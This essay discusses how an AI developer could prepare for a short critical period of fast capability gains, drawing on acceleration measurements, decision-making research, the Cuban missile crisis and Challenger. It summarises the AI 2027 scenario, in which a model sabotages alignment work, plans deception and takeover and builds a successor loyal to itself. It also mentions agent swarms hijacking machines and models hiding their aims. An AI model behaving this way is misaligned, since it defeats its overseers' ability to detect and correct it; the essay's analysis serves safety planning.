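# How an AI developer can prepare to make safety decisions in a short critical period

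## The critical period and the decisions that fall in it

An AI developer trains a model by using software to adjust billions of numbers inside it until it predicts text well, then rewarding it for finishing tasks. The handful of companies that train models at or near the highest existing level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Several of them expect their work to lead to transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating most research.

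Whether that goes well depends heavily on alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. Developers can't measure alignment directly. They see how a model behaves in tests, and it could behave well there for more than one reason.

AI developers also use their models long before the public does. This use inside the company is called internal deployment, and one of its main purposes is research on the next model. Taken further, this practice becomes recursive self-improvement, where AI models build more capable successors, in its full form without human involvement.

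A critical period, also called "crunch time", is a stretch of weeks to months in which capabilities jump and a developer has to make a few decisions that are hard to reverse. Nobody knows whether one will come, but preparing is still worthwhile because a company in the middle of one has very little time to work out how it makes decisions.

### Why the decisions might bunch together

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The paper estimates that AI research effort (roughly, the number of human researchers needed to match the contribution of all running AI systems) grows about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year while the computing power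 for running models grows about 2.5-fold. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small share, but once AI matches the human contribution, the total grows at close to the AI rate.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, making a century's worth of technological progress in one decade would take a 600-fold rise in research effort over the ten years, a little under one doubling a year. That figure already allows for discoveries getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. Their conservative case, in which training runs stop growing, gives a ten-million-fold rise, so the conclusion would hold even with much lower inputs. The weakest part of the argument is the step from thinking to discovery, because having more ideas doesn't make drug trials run faster. They require an extra factor of ten to cover experiments and equipment,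 but that factor is an assumption.

AI research has fewer constraints of this kind, because its experiments run on computers. Suppose AI systems that do research improve the software behind their successors. If one generation doubles the performance of the next, and that generation achieves only a 1.5-fold gain, progress speeds up briefly and then slows. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles performance, many times over. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of such a loop at roughly even, based on past efficiency gains in software.

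People don't think or make decisions faster when technological change speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years with the same technological change, but with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

The pressure on a developer comes from using its own models internally. A better model speeds up work on its successor, so the successor arrives sooner, and the company has to make decisions about training, using and releasing it before finishing its study of the previous model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes this has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that progress had sped up since roughly the summer of that year, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and warned that progress could outrun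 people's ability to understand and control the systems.

### What the measurements showed in late 2026

Amodei has a commercial interest in how people see his company, so the numbers matter more than his impression, though some of them also come from the company. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the second-highest level, at which the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. No area that Anthropic measured had reached the highest level. The company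 built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

An outside check followed in November. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, spent from 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic, interviewing staff and looking at internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives only part of the basis for its conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main estimates. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed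 around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. In informal polls, staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. In a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he wrote that publishing what drives the speedup would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a fair point, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR on a good deal.

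A doubling of pace doesn't necessarily mean that the loop has closed, because a tool that doubles every researcher's productivity once would look the same as the opening months of a self-sustaining loop. The evidence against a closed loop is that people still do the most important work. By McCandlish's account, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's help and much less through fully autonomous work. So the feedback is real, but for now it isn't self-sustaining. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it said it wasn't confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the assessment.

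### The decisions, and whether a company can take them back

A developer in a critical period would face at least five decisions. Practice differs between companies, so the middle column below describes the usual pattern.

| Decision | Who normally takes it | Can the company take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or continue training | Chief executive, on the advice of research and safety leads | A pause, yes: staff save the model and resume later, at the price of lost time. Continuing, only in part: the company can delete a model but keeps the knowledge of how to build it |
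| Use a new model for its own research | Research managers, with safety leads; the board seldom votes on it | On paper, at once. In practice it gets harder every week, as the model's work feeds into the next model |
| Release the model | Chief executive after a safety review, with the board informed | The company can cut off online access. It can never recall a model whose files it has published |
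| Call in outsiders | Chief executive and safety leads, with lawyers | It can end their access but can't erase what they have learned |
| Tell a government | Chief executive, usually with the board and lawyers | No |

A developer's organization chart can mislead about who makes the important decisions. In a comment under *What's going on with 'crunch time'?*, an online essay from January 2023, a reader lists thirteen kinds of decision that shape how AI turns out, and points out that a single engineer may decide to run a particular model on a particular day. Boards learn of many decisions they would call strategic only after someone else has made them.

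This problem is most serious with internal use, because no launch date forces a review and nobody outside the company sees it happen. Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, and its monitoring software analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. A company that wanted to withdraw such a model would have to find someone else to do the work and decide what to do about everything the model had already written, including code that the next model depends on.

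Training and internal use continue until someone stops them, while outsiders and officials hear nothing until someone contacts them. If its leaders can't agree, the developer will therefore carry on and tell no one outside, even though nobody chose to do either.

Telling a government is irreversible in another sense, because the company can't control what officials do with the news. They may take over part of the decision or do nothing. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 President Trump answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by dismissing the fears as "a hoax".

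### A committee vote, in fiction

The best-known example of such a decision is fictional and comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario's September 2027, the leading American developer, OpenBrain, relies on a model called Agent-4 for most of its research, much of its daily operation and its cybersecurity. When staff add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if the model had been using its abilities to sabotage that work. Probes of its internal activity also detect a lot of thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Although each result alone has an innocent explanation, the safety team thinks they have none when taken together.

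The safety team wants to pause Agent-4 and go back to the previous model. Leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Someone leaks the team's memo, the public is furious, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The worried researchers tell the committee that everything is moving too fast and that the project depends on a model they can't trust. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the lead. As a compromise, the chief executive proposes extra safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

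In this ending, the fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) summarizes another ending to the story, in which OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

The 6–4 split is invented, and a story can't show how a real committee would vote. But the scenario identifies the difficulty well. Nobody in the room is stupid or wicked, and both sides describe the same evidence correctly, but nobody seems to have settled beforehand how much evidence would be enough to stop. The committee therefore decides on the basis that a rival is two months behind. The scenario also looks optimistic, since according to its notes it is very plausible that a company would never catch such a model.

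### How long it might last

Estimates of the period's length range from a day to a decade, mostly because people are timing different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse are timing the whole technological upheaval, which they spread over ten years or less, though they warn that most of the growth could happen in a short part of it. Amodei is concerned with the time left before a particular danger. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes what he calls a naive extrapolation of METR's figures and gets full recursive self-improvement in perhaps under a year.

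A developer needs a narrower number, the time between a serious warning and the point at which the company has committed itself. The fictional scenario *AI 2027* gives the most specific timeline, about two months, with a warning in September, a vote in October, and a successor at work inside the company in November. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks on site, and Anthropic had opened the discussions earlier in the year. If a similar assessment had begun on the day the OpenBrain memo circulated, its results would have come after the successor was already running.

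Developers can partly choose how long the critical period lasts. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capability would greatly reduce the risk, and he wants developers to coordinate to get that time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits on model capability and commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing comparable data, though he saw drawbacks in Pachocki's main measure. If developers made these commitments, they would face decisions one at a time that would otherwise come all at once.

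### Plans for the period

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote his plan in January 2025 for an imaginary developer called Magma, which takes extreme risks seriously and has rivals who may not. He thinks Magma should aim for one of three outcomes. It could build AI researchers that are more capable than its human ones and just as trustworthy, and hand the safety work over to them. It could help bring about a long pause that other developers also observe. Or it could give up its place at the frontier, publicly enough to warn everyone else. Until AI meaningfully speeds up its research, Magma keeps building more capable models and puts most of its safety effort into raising awareness of the risks, preparing to get safety research from AI, and arranging very strict security.

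Naming the end states helps a developer's leadership judge whether a proposal brings the one it is aiming for closer. A proposal to "continue at almost full speed with better monitoring" starts to look questionable if nobody can say which end state it leads to. The weak point of Magma's plan is the switch from early racing to later caution, because Magma has to recognize when to switch and then change course when it has the most to lose by doing so.

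MacAskill and Moorhouse write for society at large, and much of their paper concerns weapons, space and the rights of digital minds. Their test for what to do early also applies to a company. They accept that most problems could be left to the much better AI of a few years from now, and that some should be. But some problems will arrive before that AI does, and others have a solution that is available only now. For example, people agree more readily to share power while they don't know who will hold it. Most parties would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resources after superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans) to a 20 per cent chance of everything, but that deal is no longer available once somebody has won. Other preparations have to start early because they take a long time. Replacing a chief executive can take months or years, so whoever holds the job when the period starts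 will probably still hold it when it ends.

They also propose agreeing in advance on a clear "trigger point" that marks the start of the critical period, such as when AI has automated half of the labour of machine learning researchers. Without one, each advance looks too modest to prompt anyone to act.

Another approach is to prepare what an emergency meeting would need. Formal agreements are slow (the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to enter into force), whereas a crisis meeting gives perhaps fifteen people a few days to decide using what already exists. Planners who take this approach would develop a crude method for verifying a rival's promises that inspectors could use next week before working on an elegant technical system, because money and talent for the latter will arrive after the meeting. A developer can decide in advance who attends,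 list the options and their drawbacks, and sign contracts with outside experts. This leaves more of the meeting for interpreting the new evidence, which nobody can do beforehand, but it helps only if somebody calls the meeting.

### The case against a single window

All of these plans assume that important decisions will come in a cluster, which may not happen. *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* describes the importance of decisions as a distribution over time whose shape nobody knows. Important decisions might come in several separate clusters, or they might gradually matter less as people hand more work over to machines. The most important ones might already have been made. The critical period might also look different to a government than to an AI developer. Its length matters too, since a period that lasts a day calls for different preparations from one that lasts five years.

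Anthropic does not treat the compressed version as certain. The Decoder, a news site, describes three futures that the company set out in June 2026: the trend stalls, efficiency keeps rising while humans keep directing the work, or full recursive self-improvement arrives. Anthropic places itself on the second path, where the slowest step sets the overall pace. At Anthropic, that step is already human review of code. On this path, a developer would face a long series of medium-sized decisions, none of which feels decisive. The events of 2026 fit this picture fairly well, with several training pauses months apart and no single decisive choice.

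The more troubling possibility is that a cluster comes and nobody can tell. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which examines the company's August report, agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, went further and wrote that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" looks to have been crossed already. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns more generally that it may be difficult either to detect an extreme "intelligence explosion" in advance or to rule one out, and that the evidence comes almost wholly from what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and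 colleagues, 2026) adds that the usual data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not reflect how far real research has been automated.

This objection weakens the case for some preparations more than others. A plan like Magma's, which is to race until a threshold and then change course, has a serious problem if the threshold can pass unnoticed for months. Drafted options, an agreed list of who decides what, and contracts with outside experts take few resources and work equally well for one large crisis or a dozen small ones over five years.

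## What research shows about groups deciding under time pressure

Drafting options and agreeing in advance on who decides help only if those people think well when they are short of time and afraid of the outcome. Researchers have studied groups under this kind of pressure in laboratories, in interviews with executives and fire officers, and in the records of political crises. An AI developer doesn't closely resemble any of these groups, so some findings apply to it much better than others.

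### How organizations react to a threat

In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that a threat has the same two effects on individuals, groups and organizations. Less information gets through, by fewer channels, and control passes to fewer people at higher levels. They argued that both changes push people towards the response they have practised most. Amabile and Conti (1999) summarize the paper's definition of a threat as an outside event in which people see harm coming to their vital interests. The paper reviews earlier work, including experiments on individuals under stress, and adds no new data.

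An AI developer has the most practice at training and releasing the next model. If the theory holds, frightened leaders would limit the meeting to a few people, hear less from the researchers who found the problem, and go ahead with the next model.

The evidence for threat-rigidity theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed four decades of research and found that many studies had drifted from the theory's assumptions, and that nobody had properly worked out which threats produce rigidity or under what conditions. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* argues that companies facing a technology that could destroy their business often respond actively and inventively. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that Staw and colleagues never meant rigidity as a purely negative idea, and a practised response is often the right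 one when the threat is familiar.

The danger is greatest when the threat is new. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) suggests borrowing from crew resource management, which trains flight crews to share information and speak up. A developer could also practise pausing, so that it has a familiar alternative to carrying on under stress.

### Agreeing too early

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea of groupthink in 1971. He argued that a close-knit group will drift towards agreement when it is cut off from outside opinion, under stress, and led by someone who makes a preference known. Members keep their doubts to themselves, and some shield the group from unwelcome news. The group then considers few alternatives and makes no plan for failure. Janis based this on five American fiascoes: Pearl Harbor, the push into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the escalation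 in Vietnam and, in a later edition of his book, the Watergate cover-up. He contrasted them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis.

Groupthink theory became famous with little testing. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the historical cases and eleven laboratory studies and found much more support for some parts of the theory than for others.

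Janis thought that cohesion, the closeness of the group, mattered most. Laboratory studies have given this little support, and a pooled analysis of nine found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions. There is better evidence that the leader's behaviour matters. In several experiments, groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions or used less of the available information. In one of them, groups whose leader stated a preferred solution early tended to adopt it, even though members privately agreed with it less. However, another study found that groups with directive leaders proposed more solutions.

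The procedure a group follows also affects how well it decides. In one experiment, groups that had to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority. The jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking met most of the conditions that Janis thought lead to groupthink but showed none of its symptoms, which the researchers who studied it attributed to the jury's methodical approach.

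Time pressure itself did not predict groupthink in either of the two most careful comparisons of the historical cases, though one group of researchers wanted to give it a bigger role in explaining groupthink after studying the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. A developer with only a few days to decide can still avoid groupthink.

Laboratory groups work for about an hour on an invented problem, and nobody's career depends on the answer. The finding about leaders probably still applies in a company, because the pressure to agree should be stronger when the leader can fire people. A chief executive who has said for years that slowing down would let a rival take the lead has stated a preference before the meeting starts. The chief executive could help a little by speaking last or by leaving the room for part of the discussion.

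### Fast decisions in computer companies

In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) found that groups did not decide faster by looking at less information and letting one person choose. Her team interviewed every top executive at eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985 and reconstructed ten major decisions, such as whether to develop a product or form an alliance. The four firms she calls fast took between six weeks and four months over each decision, while the four slow firms took between six and eighteen months.

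The fast teams used more information than the slow ones, mostly current information such as cash, orders and engineering milestones, which they reviewed in two or three regular meetings a week. One slow firm spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends. The fast teams also considered more options, usually three or four, and considered them at the same time. This made weak options easier to spot and gave the team a fallback. When one firm's preferred partner walked out of negotiations, its chief executive quickly closed a deal with the second choice. A slow firm explored a single product option for nine months, and when that option collapsed, the team spent another five months looking for a new one.

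Concentrating power made no consistent difference to speed. At one slow firm, an autocratic chief executive worked alone on one option for most of a year and found his whole team against it. Because a deadline was close, he then forced through an alternative that nobody had seriously analysed. Waiting for everyone to agree was also slow. At another firm, the argument lasted a year and ended when several opponents left. All four fast teams used what one executive called "consensus with qualification". They tried to reach agreement, and if they couldn't, the chief executive decided, often with the relevant vice president, after hearing everybody.

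That rule would help an AI developer, because training and internal use continue during a deadlock. Current information should help as well, since leaders who look at monitoring results and incident reports every week will need less briefing when something goes wrong.

Eisenhardt's claim that fast deciders perform better is harder to apply. She calls the evidence tenuous, and a healthy company may simply find decisions easier. She also drew her propositions from the same eight firms she uses to support them. *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt and Bourgeois, 1988) traced office politics to concentrated power, but it belongs to the same research programme, so it isn't independent confirmation. These firms also profited from committing early, whereas an AI developer may need to stop quickly and lose money. Even the fastest decision took six weeks,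 which could be most of a critical period.

### When to trust quick judgement

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting companies make fast decisions. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to choose between two. The commanders recognized the situation from more than a decade of experience, imagined how a plausible action would play out, and went ahead if it seemed likely to work. If it didn't, they adjusted the action or tried the next idea. Later studies found the same pattern in military command and on offshore oil installations.

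Klein then spent several years working with Daniel Kahneman, known for showing how intuition fails, to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert needs long practice with quick and clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test does. Experts on world politics don't meet both, and in a fifteen-year study their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

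Leaders of AI developers meet neither condition when they judge whether a new model is aligned. Few models have existed at each level of capability, and leaders get the same feedback from a model that behaves well to hide its aims as from one that is safe. A review of professions cited by Kahneman and Klein found skill in test pilots and grain inspectors, and poor performance in stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. Intelligence analysts are probably the closest comparison, because they have to work out what an adversary intends from what it allows them to see.

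The leaders' expertise makes the problem worse. Someone who is very good at predicting how a training run will go may feel equally sure about the resulting model's goals. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, where skill at one task doesn't extend to a related one and the expert can't tell where it ends. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it depends largely on whether the evidence is consistent. Ten similar tests with clean results can make a team very confident even if all ten share the same flaw. In settings like this, simple formulas often beat expert judgement, which is one argument for fixing some rules in advance.

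Other decisions at a developer do meet the conditions. A security engineer who has dealt with many intrusions may be right to shut down a server on instinct. Klein's fire officers managed with one option, while Eisenhardt's executives needed several, because the officers had met similar fires before. When nobody at the company has faced a decision before, considering several options, as the executives did, is safer.

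### Experiments on haste and organized dissent

Much of the laboratory work on time pressure concerns individuals. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988) simulated different ways of choosing between gambles and then watched people choose. When time was short, several crude methods led to better choices than a thorough method that was cut off partway through. Someone who studies the first option in full may never reach the fourth. A group meeting in a crisis probably has the same problem, so it should look briefly at every option before studying any of them at length.

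Fear of blame can also worsen a group's decisions. In an experiment that Esser describes, researchers told some groups that trainers would show a video of their discussion in class if they did badly. Close-knit groups under this threat made poor decisions, although loosely knit groups without the threat did too. In a follow-up, groups under threat did better when the researchers gave them an excuse for possible failure. This suggests that a developer should promise in advance not to punish anyone for recommending a pause that turns out to be unnecessary.

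Groups can also organize their disagreement. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared ordinary consensus with devil's advocacy, in which a member is assigned to attack the group's plan, and dialectical inquiry, in which two subgroups argue for opposing plans. Both forms of organized debate led to better recommendations than consensus, but the consensus groups liked their decisions more and were more willing to keep working together. That willingness matters in a crisis, when a leadership team has to make its next decision with the same people. Organized debate is also likely to take longer.

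Klein's premortem is quicker. A team describes its plan, then imagines that the plan was carried out and ended in disaster. Everyone takes two minutes to write down why, and a facilitator collects the reasons, starting with the leader. Having the leader go first does no harm here, because hearing the leader give reasons for failure makes it easier for others to do the same. Kahneman and Klein base the method on earlier research in which people produced more criticisms when told that an outcome was certain. They give no figure for how much it improves decisions, and a longer list of worries doesn't guarantee a better choice. But because the method takes very little time, a developer can reasonably use it without strong evidence.

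### The Cuban missile crisis

People who plan for an AI emergency often compare it with the Cuban missile crisis. On the morning of 16 October 1962, President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told him that spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Just before noon, Kennedy met with about fifteen advisers, and they discussed bombing the sites, invading the island or blockading it. Kennedy leaned strongly towards an air strike that day, and much of the argument was about how large it should be.

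The government kept the discovery secret for six days. During that time the group heard that the air force couldn't promise to destroy every missile, and several members objected to a surprise attack on a small country. By 20 October Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade, which gave Moscow time to respond and left an air strike possible. He announced the blockade on television on 22 October, and on 24 October Soviet ships stopped or turned back.

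On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, privately offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that it also remove its missiles from Turkey. The same day a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, killing the pilot. That evening Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of the missiles from Cuba on 28 October.

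One analysis that Esser reports divides the American response into two decisions. The group agreed very quickly that it needed a tough military response, which the analysis classes as groupthink, but then thought carefully about which response to choose. The same people made both decisions within a week, so the group's membership can't explain the difference.

Secrecy gave them time for that second decision. An AI developer might have less time, because a worried team's memo can leak, as it does in *AI 2027*. Delay is also risky, because Soviet crews kept working on the missiles while the advisers talked, and a suspect model used internally would keep contributing to its successor.

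The advisers didn't know how dangerous their first preference was. The Soviet force in Cuba had about 40,000 troops, several times the American estimate, and already had short-range nuclear weapons it could have used against an invasion. Soviet submarines near the blockade carried nuclear torpedoes. The Americans who took part learned some of this only decades later. This gives a developer a reason to prefer options it can reverse, because all its estimates may be missing the same crucial fact.

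President Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings during the Cuban missile crisis, and on the tapes his brother Robert repeatedly argues for military action. Robert's memoir *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969, presents him as an early opponent of the air strike, and the popular story of calm and open debate owes a lot to it. The historian Sheldon Stern, who compared the recordings with the memoir, is one of its sharpest critics. On 27 October the president wanted to accept a trade of the Soviet missiles in Cuba for American missiles in Turkey, but most of his advisers opposed it. He settled the matter with a handful of them and did not tell the rest. Dean Acheson, who had advised Kennedy during the crisis, attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck".

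The crisis therefore supports group deliberation less strongly than Janis believed when he first wrote about it, before the public knew the tapes existed. The days of discussion probably prevented an early air strike. But the outcome also depended on the president overruling his group, Khrushchev being willing to back down, and nobody firing a nuclear weapon by mistake.

### Famous cases with known endings

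Janis chose well-known disasters and successes, so he knew each outcome before he looked for faults in the process. Knowing the outcome makes faults easier to find in a failure, even when the group was careful. One analyst found all eight symptoms of groupthink in the failed American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980, while a more systematic comparison found that the group had decided carefully. Historians also rarely study careless groups that succeeded by luck.

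Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) examined 19 international crises involving American presidents between 1947 and 1973, and scored the faults in each decision process separately from the outcome. Crises where the process had more faults tended to end worse for American interests and to increase international conflict more. This is better evidence than one famous case, but it covers a single country, and the scores still depend on accounts by people who knew the result. AI developers have even fewer cases to learn from, and when a developer pauses, nobody can see what would have happened if it hadn't.

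The best-supported findings are that a leader who pushes a preference narrows the discussion and that intuition needs regular conditions and good feedback to be reliable. Several experiments using different tasks found the first. On the second, Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions. Fewer experiments support organized dissent, majority voting and protection from blame. The advice to compare several options at once and to let the chief executive break a deadlock comes mainly from Eisenhardt's study of eight firms, and the case for a few days of secrecy comes from one crisis.

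## The Challenger launch decision of 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. Their managers withdrew the advice before midnight. An AI developer could face a similar decision, with worried experts, incomplete evidence and a few hours to decide. The Challenger decision is unusually well documented because the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* includes long testimony from most of the people involved.

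### The joint and the cold

Each booster was a stack of steel cases that crews joined at the launch site. Each shuttle had six of these connections, called field joints. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around every joint to keep the hot gas in. When the booster fired, the pressure bent the steel and widened the gap that the rings had to fill. The gap was fully open after about 0.6 seconds, so a ring squashed in its groove had to spring back almost at once.

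According to the Rogers Commission, a squeezed rubber O-ring recovers its shape five times as readily at 75°F (24°C) as at 30°F (−1°C). The air was at 36°F when Challenger launched, and the joint that failed was at about 28°F, give or take 5 degrees. Its O-rings probably didn't spring back fast enough to fill the gap in the joint as it opened at ignition. Cameras recorded puffs of smoke from the joint less than a second after ignition, and a flame about 58 seconds into the flight. The leaking gas then weakened or burned through the main fuel tank.

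Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, had distrusted the joint since 1977, when its gap opened under pressure in a test. Thiokol had expected the gap to close. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as a part that had no dependable backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed. The Rogers Commission found that managers at NASA and Thiokol still believed the second ring would nearly always hold if the first one failed.

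### The evening of 27 January

NASA called off the launch on 27 January because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9.38 the next morning. At two o'clock on the afternoon of the 27th, the mission's managers heard that the temperature would stay in the low twenties for about 11 hours. They discussed drains, showers and fire equipment, but nobody mentioned the O-rings.

At Thiokol's plant in Utah, the engineer Robert Ebeling heard the forecast, called his colleagues together, and then phoned Allan McDonald, who represented Thiokol at the launch site in Florida. McDonald got a forecast of about 26°F for the launch and insisted that Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, be involved so that engineers would make the decision. In the first conference call, at 5.45 p.m. Florida time, Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at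 Marshall, understood this as advice to delay. He urged his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston. Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions and didn't call Aldrich.

The main call began at 8.45. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had worked on the seals, explained that cold would harden the O-rings, so that using them would be like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. His best evidence was a launch in January 1985, when the joints were at 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any launch so far. Soot had blown past the first ring in two joints and turned long stretches of grease jet black. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Lund then presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F.

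The Marshall managers objected. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past the rings on a launch at 75°F, and Boisjoly answered that the cold launch had been much worse. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, argued that the charts didn't change NASA's existing reasons for flying with the joint. He also complained that Thiokol was writing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

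At about 10.30 Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in Utah, told the group that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went up to the managers with photographs and a sketch of the joint, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund and three other managers agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the second ring would seal if the first didn't.

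Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke. Mulloy testified that he didn't know what had happened in the private discussion, because all the sites had muted their lines. McDonald, who was in the room with Mulloy and Reinartz, kept arguing after the call ended. He said he wouldn't want to explain this launch to a board of inquiry. They told him it wasn't his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice.

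Around 11.30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich and told him that rough seas might stop ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they didn't mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard that Thiokol had raised a concern and that it had been resolved, but he wasn't part of the formal launch chain and told nobody above him. Aldrich, Jesse Moore (the senior NASA official responsible for the flight), the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections.

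### What the flight records could support

The argument about temperature compared flights on which rings were damaged. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times, and crews had recovered the boosters from all but one flight. Seven flights had erosion, soot or heat marks in a field joint, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. On a graph of these seven alone, temperature seems to make little difference, because the coldest and warmest flights each had two affected joints. The Rogers Commission printed this graph next to one that includes the undamaged flights, where the link between temperature and damage is hard to miss.

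| Joint temperature | Flights with recovered boosters | Flights with field-joint damage | Modelled chance of damage to each first ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31°F (no earlier flight) | 0 | – | 82% |
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 26% falling to 10% |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 | 7% falling to 5% |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 | 4% falling to 1% |

If temperature had been irrelevant, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been 1 in 253. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm flights comes from the same data.

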